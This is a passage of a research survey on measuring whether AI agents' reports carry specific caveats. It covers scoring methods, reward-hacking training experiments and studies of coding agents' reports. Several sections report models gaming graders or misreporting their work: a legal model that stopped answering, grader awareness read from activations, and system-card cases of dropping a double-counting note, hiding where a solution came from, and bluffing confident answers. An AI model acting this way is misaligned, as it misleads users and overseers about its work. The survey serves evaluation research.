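A program can do part of this measurement. *TreeReview* (2025) uses ITF-IDF, a measure from earlier work by Du and colleagues, which gives a review comment a lower score if similar comments occur elsewhere in the same review or in reviews of other papers. It measures similarity by converting comments into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. The comparison with other papers' reviews resembles a formula used in search engines, log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain a term. With 100 reports and base-2 logarithms, a caveat found in 50 of them would score 1, and a caveat found in only one would score 6.6. This method requires no judge, but an agent could raise its score by rewording the same empty warning if the program failed to recognize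 the versions as similar. A later section covers related measures of boilerplate in company filings.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of judge. A stock warning about double charges looks specific unless it is tested against other payment tasks, so Liang and colleagues' shuffle within subject categories is a good model. Replacing names also matters, because "retry.py may need further testing" fits no other task as written, although the file name adds little information. Even with both precautions, an agent can pass by naming a trivial problem or inventing one, so the judge should also check the caveat against the task it was written for.

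### How well one report predicts another

Sometimes the auditor can get a second report on the same task, for example from a reviewer who has read the task record. If the agent's report contains information about the work, it should help predict the second report's contents. This idea comes from peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check directly. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends peer prediction to written reports by using a language model to estimate how likely one report is, given another.

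Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, built a score called GEM on the same principle:

GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Here x is the report under test and y is the second report. One language model first rewrites both reports in a standard style, so that shared habits of wording affect the score less. Another model then reads y one word fragment at a time and assigns each fragment a probability, once with x in its prompt and once without. Multiplying the fragment probabilities within each pass gives the two probabilities in the formula. The average score over many tasks estimates the mutual information between the reports.

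Suppose a reviewer's report on the payment function states that customers could pay twice. Before the model sees the agent's report, it gives that statement a probability of 1 in 1,000. If report B, which discloses the double charge, raises the probability to 1 in 4, it scores log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. If report A, with its line about further testing, raises it only to 1 in 800, it scores about 0.3 bits.

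A variant called GEM-S also shows the model a synopsis of the task both times, such as a paper's abstract. For an agent, the synopsis could be the user's request. If the user asked for payment retries, a stock warning about double charges would score low, because readers can guess that risk from the request. Disclosing that the agent skipped a test would score higher, since the request gives no hint of it.

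Xu and colleagues tested GEM on reviews of 300 ICLR papers. When they added the same meaningless sentences to every review, a GPT-4o examiner that graded the reviews directly raised its scores by only about 0.1 standard deviations, while GEM and GEM-S showed no significant rise. The examiner did worse on fictitious reviews that a model wrote after seeing only the abstract, scoring them 0.72 standard deviations higher than the real reviews, while GEM-S scored them 0.57 lower. Polished wording explains only part of that gap, because having GPT-4o rephrase the real reviews raised the examiner's scores by just 0.19. But the examiner was more sensitive than GEM when Xu and colleagues deleted every other sentence, and it agreed slightly better with an instructor's grades for students' reviews.

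Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler method that is close to a swap test. They show a model two reports and ask whether both come from the same source. Some pairs really do, and others are shuffled. The score is

share of real pairs accepted + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

If the model accepts 85% of real pairs and rejects 90% of shuffled ones, the score is 0.75. The score is about 0 when the reports contain only generic caveats, because the model can't distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones.

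Robertson and Koyejo tried this method on translations, summaries and peer reviews. They told some models to be faithful and others to distort the content or make little effort. When they padded one set of summaries with runs of the letter X, the method still ranked a faithful pair above a mixed one 76% of the time, compared with 65% for a model that judged quality with the source and 50%, or chance, for one without it. Peer reviews were much harder, and the method ranked pairs correctly only 54% of the time. It still separated the two groups when averaged over many reviews, which makes it more suitable for comparing agents than for grading a single report. A model that judged the reviews' quality without the papers did worse than chance, favoring the distorted and low-effort reviews over the faithful ones.

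The strongest recent results are from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. Their best method splits the second report into single statements and has a model decide which of them the first report supports. It then does the same with a report on an unrelated task and subtracts:

share of statements supported, same task − share supported, unrelated task

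Suppose the reviewer's report on the payment function contains five statements, and so does a report on a dashboard. The agent's report B supports three of the statements about the payment function and none of those about the dashboard, so it scores 3/5 − 0/5 = 0.6. Report A might support one statement in each, that the code needs more testing, and so score 1/5 − 1/5 = 0.

Xu and colleagues ran 30 tests in which they tried to raise a text's score without adding information, by padding it, rephrasing it, or making its opinions more positive, negative, extreme or hedged. They succeeded against four models acting as ordinary judges in 18 to 26 of the tests, against GEM in 7, and against the statement method in none. One of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 20 tests but failed none when it answered the statement method's narrower questions, so the improvement came from the method rather than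 from a better model.

The hedging test is the most relevant to agents' reports. It changed claims like "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit". On long answers to questions, this raised the four judges' scores by 0.30 to 0.79 standard deviations. Making every claim as strong as possible also raised them, by 0.18 to 0.62, so some of the gain probably came simply from having a model rewrite the text. But hedging raised every judge's scores more than boldness did, and a model trained against such a judge could learn to hedge even when it is certain.

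These methods rest on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that rewriting a report without looking at the task again can't add information about the task. Padding and rewording therefore can't raise the true mutual information, but the scores only estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by ε in either direction, rewriting can still raise the average score by up to 2ε. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed set of tricks, and a model in training could find new ones.

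The theorem doesn't cover an agent that goes back to the task record for more details. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that an agent could increase its overlap with the second report by adding as much source material as possible, useful or not. An agent that lists every file it opened might score well this way. The GEM paper also warns that if one model writes all the reference reports, the score may unfairly favor that model. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might also overlook the same defects, and the score would then give no credit for mentioning them.

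### Specificity scores from peer review

Peer reviewers of scientific papers also write generic caveats. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors at a 2023 computational linguistics conference flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague, surface-level criticism. Researchers have since developed several scores for specificity, most of which need only the review and a judge.

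One common scale rates a comment from 1 to 5 on both grounding, or identifying the part of the paper at issue, and stating what is wrong there. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) includes the scale in its grading prompts, and *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses it to compare reviews across conferences and years. In the second paper's guidelines, a comment that some captions should define all their variables gets 3, because it states the problem clearly but doesn't specify which figures have it. A comment that the results in Figure 7 seem "out of place" gets 4, because it identifies the figure but leaves the problem unclear.

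That order may suit authors, who know their paper well, but it fits agents' reports poorly. "The retry function needs attention" would score 4, and "something in this change can charge customers twice" would score 3, though most engineers would rather have the second sentence. A version of the scale for agents should at least give separate scores for saying where the problem is and what it can do.

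*PRISM* (2026) splits a review into single comments and rates each from 0 to 2 on actionability, specificity, justification, whether it proposes a solution, and tone. A comment rated 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 gets 8/10, or 0.8, and the review's score is the average over its comments. Rating each comment separately makes it harder to hide a vague one among good ones. But omissions don't lower the score, so an agent's report scored this way could get full marks for one polished remark about a two-second delay without mentioning the double charge. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) addresses part of the problem by assessing completeness and correctness as well as specificity.

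Automatic counts are cheaper and much easier to fool. *ActReview* (2026) uses the formula

Spec = L + 0.5T + 0.3Q

L is the number of references to places such as "Section 3" or "Table 1", T is the number of different terms in capital letters, and Q is the number of quantitative details. The sentence "In Section 3, Section 4 and Table 2, the API and JSON handling may need further testing" scores at least 4 because it names three places and two terms. "The main result is invalid because the test examples were also in the training data" scores 0, even though this flaw could be reason enough to reject the paper. *ActReview* treats the formula as a lightweight heuristic and also scores reviews against criteria written for each example. If agents were trained with the formula as their only reward, they would probably learn to write warnings full of file names and abbreviations.

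Human and model judges both have biases. *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (2025) cites evidence that people rating a review's helpfulness may favor longer reviews and ones that recommend accepting their paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) scores verifiability separately from grounding, and averages the scores of three models to reduce the bias of any one judge. Averaging won't remove a bias that all three share, such as the preference for hedged text in the tests above.

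Even an imperfect judge can help writers to be more specific. Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025 in which a system of language models alerted reviewers to vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in their reviews. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, so a preference for length could explain part of this result. A similar system could prompt an agent to specify which test it means or what happens when the test fails. Reviewers could go back to the paper for the answer, but an agent that has lost part of its record might make up the detail.

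### What each measure needs, and what specificity leaves out

The choice between these measures depends mainly on what the auditor has.

| Measure | Known defects | Many tasks | Judge model | Can still reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio and mutual information | Yes | Yes | Only to sort caveats | A stock sentence on the right tasks |
| Brier score | Yes | Yes | No | Defects left in on purpose |
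| Swap test | No | Yes | Yes, or a person | Invented or trivial problems |
| Prediction of a second report | No, but a second report | For averages and contrast | Yes | Useless details from the task |
| Specificity rubric | No | No | Yes, or a person | Invented or trivial problems |

Known defects take a lot of work to obtain, but they are easier to get for agents than for scientific papers, because a developer can plant faults in code and record where they are. An auditor could calculate the mutual information on a few hundred tasks with planted faults, then check whether a measure that takes less work ranks the same agents in the same order. The auditor could also test recoverability, the share of questions about the work that a reader can answer from the report alone, which a later section covers.

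A specificity score can't replace these checks, because it doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. "The retry function writes full card numbers to the log" would get a 5 on the rubric even if the function logged nothing, because the sentence names a place and a problem and would fit few other tasks. An engineer might then spend an afternoon looking for the leak, which is worse than the few seconds a generic caveat wastes. The grader has to open the code or the task record to catch the false claim.

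Even measures that use known defects don't account for how much each defect matters. Benish notes that information theory doesn't consider the meaning or value of the possible outcomes. Learning whether a patient with even odds survived provides one bit, the same as learning the result of a coin toss. Suppose half of all payment changes cause a delay that costs the shop $10, and one in a hundred causes a double charge that costs $50,000. A caveat that always reveals correctly whether there is a delay carries 1 bit, while an equally reliable caveat about double charges carries only 0.08. If the engineer can fix each problem for free once they know about it, the first caveat saves an average of $5 per change and the second saves $500. A grader that scores caveats by bits would still give the delay caveat about twelve times the score.

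## Training experiments: which rewards teach models to hedge

In the payoff model, a grader that only checks whether a report contains a caveat favors vague reports. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on an equally shallow reward, using legal questions instead of coding tasks. The model almost stopped answering, although a limit on the length of its output may explain much of the change. In Anthropic's records of training its own models, expecting a grader seems to make models add hedges in some cases and leave out a warning that the user needed in others.

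### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, and 16 sets of yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The instructions told the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

r = 1.0c + 0.7j + 0.3w

Here c is the number of citations, j the number of legal jargon terms and w the number of words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. The score does not depend on whether the response gives an answer or whether that answer is right.

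The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the algorithm compared each response with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage became more likely. After 476 updates, Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on 320 new questions.

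| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 65.7% accuracy on the 10.9% of questions answered gives 7.2% overall. It is unclear whether the model's legal judgment changed, because the 65.7% comes from about 35 answers and the true figure could be from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20% (one correct answer out of five).

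Sahoo and Shenk call the result the Saul Goodman effect, after a lawyer in a television series. On one contract question, the untrained model correctly wrote only "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about the principle that one invalid clause does not void the rest of a contract, and never said yes or no. The opening, which Sahoo and Shenk print, is confident and has no hedges. The experiment is therefore about failing to commit to an answer, which is related to hedging but not the same. An agent with this habit might explain at length how payment retries work without stating whether its own retry function works.

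### Why a tie is not enough

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never committing to an answer is optimal under such a reward. It assumes that the model can produce the same citations, jargon and length whether or not it gives an answer. The argument then has two steps:

1. The reward ignores the answer line, so removing that line from a response does not change the score.
2. A model that commits will sometimes do so briefly, as in a bare "Answer: Yes". Brief answers have few citations, little jargon and few words, so they lower its average score.

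A model that never answers therefore scores at least as well as any model with the same average features, and better than one that sometimes gives short answers.

This result is weaker than "optimal" may suggest. The reward is lower for short responses, but a long essay gets the same reward whether or not it ends with an answer. Outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at the optimum of the usual training formula. The untrained model answered 90% of the time, so equal rewards alone would have left the rate near 90%, and something else must have pushed it down to 11%.

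The output limit is the likely cause. In both training and testing, the software cut off every response at 256 tokens (word fragments). The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 over the second half, and was 256 at the end. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, far more than the limit allowed. Because the instructions put the answer last, a response that reached the limit lost its answer.

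The sizes of the rewards suggest the same thing. One standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so the 86 words that the model added raised its reward by about 0.39. An answer line takes the place of two other words, which would have added less than 0.01. The model therefore had much more to gain by writing up to the limit than by leaving out the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or the limit cut its answers off, and that testing the trained model with a larger limit would show which. They also used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights.

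Either explanation matters for agents. If a reward favors long reports and the agent lists known problems last, a length limit could cut off the disclosure, or a reader could stop before reaching it, even if the agent never learned to avoid disclosing problems.

### Three fixes, and how they carry over to reports

Sahoo and Shenk propose three changes to the reward but did not train a model with any of them.

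The first adds a correctness term, which is plus one for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and zero for none, multiplied by a weight. With any positive weight, adding a correct answer to a given text raises its score. But a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and the average response late in training about 1.0, so the weight would have to be greater than about 2 to make a short correct answer competitive.

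Even then, the incentive depends on how accurate the model is. If its answer is right with probability p, answering gains it 2p − 1 times the weight on average. At the untrained model's 55.6% accuracy, this is only 0.11 times the weight. A model that did no better than chance would gain nothing by answering.

The second fix deducts at least 0.5 (a rough estimate) from any response without an answer, so the grader does not need to know which answer is right. Sahoo and Shenk recommend combining this with two easier changes: asking for the answer first, and capping the reward for length below what the output limit allows.

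This fix works for legal questions because a yes or no commits the model to an answer that someone can later check. The equivalent for an agent's report would be a penalty for leaving out a limitations section. "Further testing may be needed" would avoid that penalty, so the penalty would work the same way as mention credit. To make the fix work for reports, the developer would have to require a statement that could turn out false, such as "no test was skipped".

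The third fix counts only citations that exist in a database of case law. Sahoo and Shenk found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed a format check. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, closely resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. A few of the odd names may be real cases that the extraction program shortened, but nobody can tell from the format alone. A grader that rewards agents for naming files and tests has the same problem, because a correctly formatted name may not refer to a real file or test.

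One of Sahoo and Shenk's tools for detecting this kind of training failure, a score from 0 to 1 for how lawyerly a response looks, also failed. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and could no longer separate good responses from bad ones, mainly because it depended on length, which the reward was already increasing. A monitor for generic caveats would fail in the same way if it counted the features that earn the reward.

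### Reading grader awareness from activations

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately made their reward easy to exploit. The best evidence from a commercial model is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that its developer publishes at release. During training, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes seemed able to predict how a grader would score it. Its researchers examined this in coding environments, sets of training tasks with their tools and graders.

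Models rarely put this awareness into words, so the researchers looked for it in activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short English description. For each transcript, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's text and had a judge look for references to grading. A Claude model then read the relevant descriptions with their context and a summary of the task, and decided whether the transcript showed unspoken awareness of a grader, and of which kind. Anthropic distinguishes nominal awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

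Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds were more common in environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for "grader hacking", where the model might exploit a grader that is itself a model, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. But Anthropic sorted the environments by features such as their prompts and objectives, and did not assign graders at random, so other differences between the groups could contribute to the gap.

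The autoencoder can also make things up, so the researchers checked its output with a second method. They recorded the model's activation at the end of a plain prompt, "The Assistant is writing code:", and at the end of versions which added that this was a training episode, that a grader would score the style, or that the code exploited a model judge. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a direction, v, that roughly stands for the added idea. The match for a token with activation a is

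cosine similarity of (a − average activation) and v

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, they were higher in the transcripts that the first method had flagged. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the autoencoder, since the second method uses its descriptions only to sort the transcripts. A third method, which breaks activations into many features, found nothing usable. Anthropic suspects either that its set of features lacked this concept or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

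The researchers then compared snapshots of the model from different points in training. Both kinds of awareness became more common in the high-risk environments, and the nominal kind increased more. A monitor that searched only the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that the task did not contain also flagged more episodes as training progressed. It flagged far fewer than the autoencoder did, so a developer who relied on that monitor alone would miss most of what the autoencoder detects.

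### Suppressing the awareness

These results show only that awareness is correlated with certain kinds of training. To test whether awareness affects what the model writes, the researchers used steering, which alters activations while the model is running. They computed three directions for grader awareness from pairs of prompts like those above, and steered the model away from each one at every layer. They kept the steering weak enough that the output did not get noticeably worse. For comparison, they used a direction computed from two sentences unrelated to grading, one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

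They tracked three habits in the text that the model addressed to users:

- hedging minor decisions by flagging them as judgment calls
- "virtue signaling" about its own conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common when the researchers suppressed awareness. The model's reward for behavior in these environments also fell, most of all with the direction that targeted exploitation most specifically. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and left its solutions and overall approach largely the same, although Anthropic did not quantify steering's other effects.

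The simplest explanation is that graders in these environments reward a careful, dutiful tone, and that the model uses it more when it represents a grader as present. The experiment shows that this awareness affects hedging, but only suggests that hedging earned the reward. Hedging, virtue signaling and declarations fell together, so the drop in reward could come from losing any of them or from some change that nobody measured.

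These hedges also differ slightly from generic caveats because they are about the particular task. For example, "I set the delay between retries to two seconds, which is a judgment call" resembles the trivial disclosure in the payoff model.

Anthropic cautions that the researchers studied a version of the model that differs from the released one in important ways. It also says that the effects were mostly superficial, and it doubts that some of the habits are desirable. Suppressing awareness did not cause any egregious increase in misaligned behavior. Nobody tested whether pushing the model toward awareness makes it exploit graders more.

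The habits may also be weaker in real use. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model. In another test, researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and swapping in parts of the software that runs the deployed model. The three habits and the reward declined, but awareness fell only modestly. If awareness were the only cause, it should have fallen about as clearly as the habits did, so something else in the training prompts must also encourage them. These results don't show how many of the hedges reach users. The same card's test of code summaries, covered in the next section, gives more direct evidence on this.

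People also disagree about how such awareness affects models' behavior. In a LessWrong discussion, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant describes Anthropic's Opus models as "obeying an overpowering urge" to appear successful. On this view, a model can agree that users dislike the behavior and still not change it. Another participant replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Anthropic's steering result supports the second view for part of the effect, because weakening the belief weakened the habits. The results with edited prompts are still compatible with the first view, because the habits declined much more clearly than the belief did.

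### What later system cards add

Anthropic's later system cards also analyze grader awareness, but those analyses do not repeat the steering experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, measures awareness that the model puts into words. A Claude model read full transcripts and flagged those in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. It flagged most long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. On matched coding tasks, the rate was about the same as for Claude Opus 5, a model from July. In environments meant to teach alignment, helpfulness and honesty, the rate was only about 5% at the end of training.

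In September, the rate stayed roughly flat during training, unlike in June. The two findings are compatible because the June finding concerns activations in an earlier model, while the September finding concerns words in a later one. Anthropic also separated long episodes from short ones in September, because length strongly affected the rate and episode lengths had shifted during training. Without a similar correction, a change in length could account for some of an apparent increase.

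The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on verbalized grader awareness, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The evidence for a causal link between awareness and hedging still comes mainly from the June experiment.

### When the pressure removes a warning

In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes an agent auditing expenses. Two overlapping rules applied to the same receipt, so charging under both would count it twice. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the autoencoder produced descriptions such as "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The agent's final output gave the double-counted total without the note.

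The planned note was the kind of specific disclosure that users need. If the descriptions are accurate, the model dropped it because it expected a lenient grader. In the steering experiment, representing a grader led to more remarks about minor decisions. Both results fit a model that has learned to write what it expects a grader to reward, which may mean more small admissions and fewer important ones. But the audit can't show how often this happens, because it covers a single transcript from an early snapshot, and Anthropic picked that transcript from a pool that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

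The other cards contain similar cases. Anthropic lists "suppressing a material caveat" among the patterns it found in Mythos 5.1, meaning that the model internally represents a caveat as important but leaves it out. In one coding task, Mythos 5 found the finished solution in the project's history and used it. The task did not forbid this, but the final report presented a clean result without mentioning where it came from. When the model justified its choice, Anthropic's autoencoder described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. These reports omit the disclosure without substituting a generic caveat, which is the better choice in the payoff model when mention credit is low.

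A broader review of Opus 5's training, in which Anthropic used models to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes, also found pressure against hedging. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model gave confident final answers that its own reasoning did not support, mostly in mathematics. On a cube-folding puzzle, for example, it reasoned that the typical answer was B and that, without a clearer picture, it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked through the folds.

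In another case, from a multiple-choice evaluation, the model calculated a company's working capital as $3,300, which was not among the options. It chose $3,600 and decided to leave out a subtotal that would have revealed the mismatch. Misleading answers at least this severe occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. Staff who tried the model also complained of overconfident claims, which it often followed with theatrical retractions. Although Opus 5 hedged its answers less, Anthropic measured a substantial improvement in how well it disclosed its own bad or lazy behavior.

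Opus 5 guessed boldly on puzzles that have an answer key, but it hedged almost constantly in automated interviews about its own circumstances, where nobody can check its answers. In those interviews, 96.9% of its responses warned that its reports about itself were unreliable, and 74.1% suggested that it might be positive only because of its training. These statements may be true, but at that frequency they are generic caveats. Anthropic suggests that the second hedge may come from discussions of the topic in the training data, so it is not necessarily a product of reward.

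### Human raters and model judges

Earlier research on human feedback found mostly the same pressure against expressed doubt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the data used for this training and found that raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. Training on these scores can teach a model to stop saying that it is unsure.

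*Machine Bullshit* (2025), whose title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, seems at first to find the opposite. It sorts such speech into four kinds:

- empty rhetoric, which is fluent but adds nothing
- weasel words, which are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim
- paltering, which uses true statements to mislead
- unverified claims

Training on human feedback made the models more prone to this kind of speech. Asking models to reason step by step particularly increased empty rhetoric and paltering, and weasel words were the most common strategy on political subjects. The paper also measures indifference to truth directly, by comparing a model's claims with what it internally treats as likely. The measure is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means they are uncorrelated. After training on human feedback,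 the correlation was weaker.

The two sets of findings are compatible because raters react differently to weasel words than to expressions of doubt. A rater who prefers confident, pleasant text may well reward "This should work well in most situations", which is vague, and will mark down "I am not sure this works when the connection drops", which is more informative. Such feedback can therefore teach a model to be vague while sounding sure.

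Newer model judges can favor hedged text instead. All four judges in the hedging test by Xu and colleagues gave it higher scores. Nobody in that test trained a model on the scores, but the result makes the old finding about human raters an unreliable guide to what a current grader rewards. A developer who plans to use a model judge can easily test it by adding the same hedge to a sample of good and bad reports and comparing the scores before and after.

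### Which way the pressure runs

Much of the apparent conflict arises because a hedge can either replace an answer, as when a model declines to say yes or no, or accompany one, as when a model adds a generic caveat to finished code.

When a hedge replaces the answer, the main factor is the cost of being wrong. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k and no answer earns 0, then answering pays on average when the probability of being right satisfies

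p > k / (1 + k)

With k at 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k at 3 it is 75%. With no penalty for errors, k is 0 and even a wild guess raises the expected score. This would explain the guess on the cube puzzle if its grader gave wrong answers the same score as blank ones. It does not explain the made-up analysis, because grading against an answer key would give the same score to a guess the model admitted was a guess. The formula does not cover Sahoo and Shenk's reward, which gave nothing for a right answer and took nothing away for a wrong one.

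A factual test in Anthropic's September card uses the middle rule, adding one point for a correct answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was about the same, which would happen if about half of the additional answers were right. A developer's choice between the two models would therefore have depended on whether they counted only correct answers or only errors.

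When a model hedges but still answers, the grader might add m for a humble tone and deduct d for sounding unsure, which changes the reward by m − d. Neither quantity depends on whether the work is sound. If m is larger, the model earns the most reward by always hedging, and if d is larger, by never hedging. Reversing the grader's preference about tone therefore only replaces one uninformative habit with the other.

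Training methods can amplify a small preference of this kind. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so a bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the other reward differences in that group. The effect is easy to calculate for eight attempts at a coding task, four of which end with a generic caveat that earns an extra 0.02.

| Outcome of the eight attempts | Advantage with the caveat | Advantage without it |
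|---|---|---|
| All pass, each earning 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Four pass and earn 1, and this attempt is one of them | +1.02 | +0.98 |

In the first row, the caveat is the only difference between the attempts, so it determines the whole update. A bonus of 0.2 would produce the same row as a bonus of 0.02, and the result is also the same if all eight attempts fail. The second row assumes that the caveat is equally common among passing and failing attempts. In that row, code quality determines most of the update and the caveat hardly matters.

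An agent trained this way would learn its caveats mostly from tasks on which every attempt was equally good or equally bad, where the caveat doesn't help a reader tell which attempt to trust. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small bonus stays small. In the standard version, giving mention credit little weight in the rubric may not keep its influence small, especially late in training, when the model passes most of its tasks every time.

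## Studies of agents' reports and of how well hedges track errors

Agents' reports leave out much that the agents would tell a user who asked. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, had coding agents work on real software bugs and then tested how well a model could answer questions about the work. The model scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports and 92.7% when it read the full task record. (The team works at Tencent and is not the one that developed GEM.)

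### What a reader can recover

The study, called CTXGAP, covers 37 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real problems in Python projects. Each bug comes with hidden tests that show whether a fix works. The researchers gave the agent four instructions in turn: investigate without changing code, implement a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each one, they took these steps:

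1. A model read the task record so far and listed facts about the work, such as a failed attempt, a decision or a risk. It rated each fact from 1 (trivial) to 3 (could change the user's instructions or judgment).
2. For a sample of the facts rated 2 or 3, a model wrote a question and a reference answer.
3. A reader model answered the questions from the user's instructions and the agent's reports up to that point. The same model also answered them from the full record. It answered three times in each case.
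4. A judge compared each answer with the reference and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0.

The researchers dropped questions that a reader could fully answer from the bug description, and questions that nobody could answer even from the full record. This left 4,799 of the 4,855 questions. Recoverability is the average score on those that remained.

In the payment example, the questions might be which test the agent skipped, what happens when the processor's reply times out, and which fix the agent tried first. A reader could answer two of the three from report B and none from report A. Adding "Further testing may be needed" never raises this score, because it doesn't answer any question about the work.

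Lost context explains little of the gap, because the agent itself scored 93.6% when the researchers copied its paused session and asked it the same questions. The researchers also varied how much the reader model saw.

| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal displayed | 25,477 | 73.6% |
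| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The top row is closest to the situation of a user who reads only the final report, although many of the questions are about earlier steps that an earlier report may have covered. The bottom two rows show that hiding the agent's private reasoning lowers the score by less than 4 points, so a grader with only the tool logs could check most of what a report should contain.

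The gap also remains when the work succeeds. The hidden tests confirmed 30 of the 37 fixes. At the last step of those 30 tasks, readers of the reports scored 57.1% and readers of the full record scored 91.9%, with a gap in 28 of the tasks. The agents had just been explicitly asked to assess the remaining risk, so they should have been unusually forthcoming in these reports.

### Mentioned, but without enough detail

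To find out how the information gets lost, two people examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. For each fact, they decided whether the reports mentioned it and whether the reports said enough to answer the question.

| Share of the lost information | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned, but without enough detail | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Not mentioned | 42.1% | 33.7% |
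| Enough detail, but the reader missed it | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Annotator B was unsure about the remaining 3.4%. Both 95% intervals for the top row include 50%, so this category is the largest but may not be a majority. The annotators agreed on 86% of their judgments about mention and 82% of those about detail. If their estimates are about right, a grader that gives credit for a mention would count roughly half of the lost information as reported.

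Most of these mentions are probably not generic caveats. In one task involving Django, a framework for building websites, the agent wrote two test scripts. `fake_psql.py` stood in for a database program and printed the settings passed to it, and `e2e_check.py` opened a database session with and without a password. The report mentioned that the agent had used a fake psql program for testing, but it did not name the scripts or explain what each one did. When asked for the scripts' names and purposes, the reader with the full record was right all three times, and the reader with the reports never was. The sentence about the fake program would pass a swap test, because few other tasks involve one.

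An engineer could probably accept the fix without knowing the names of the scripts, and Xu and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Another Django case is more worrying. The agent had worked out that, on sites with certain custom user accounts, its change could cause a server error when someone changed their password and then opened the site on another device. The old code would have logged them out instead. The reports did not convey this, just as report A leaves out the double charge.

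Reports may be especially likely to omit failures. A model that classified the missing information labeled 89% of what was missing about failures as "not conveyed", compared with 55% of what was missing about progress. The label is loose, because human annotators found that the reports did mention some of those facts.

### Adding a mention and adding evidence

Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the reports. They took 99 facts that the annotators had marked as mentioned without enough detail and made two new versions of each report, one with an extra mention of the subject and the other with an excerpt of evidence from the task record. Three models answered the questions.

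| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original report | 0.367 |
| With another mention | 0.365 |
| With evidence | 0.554 |

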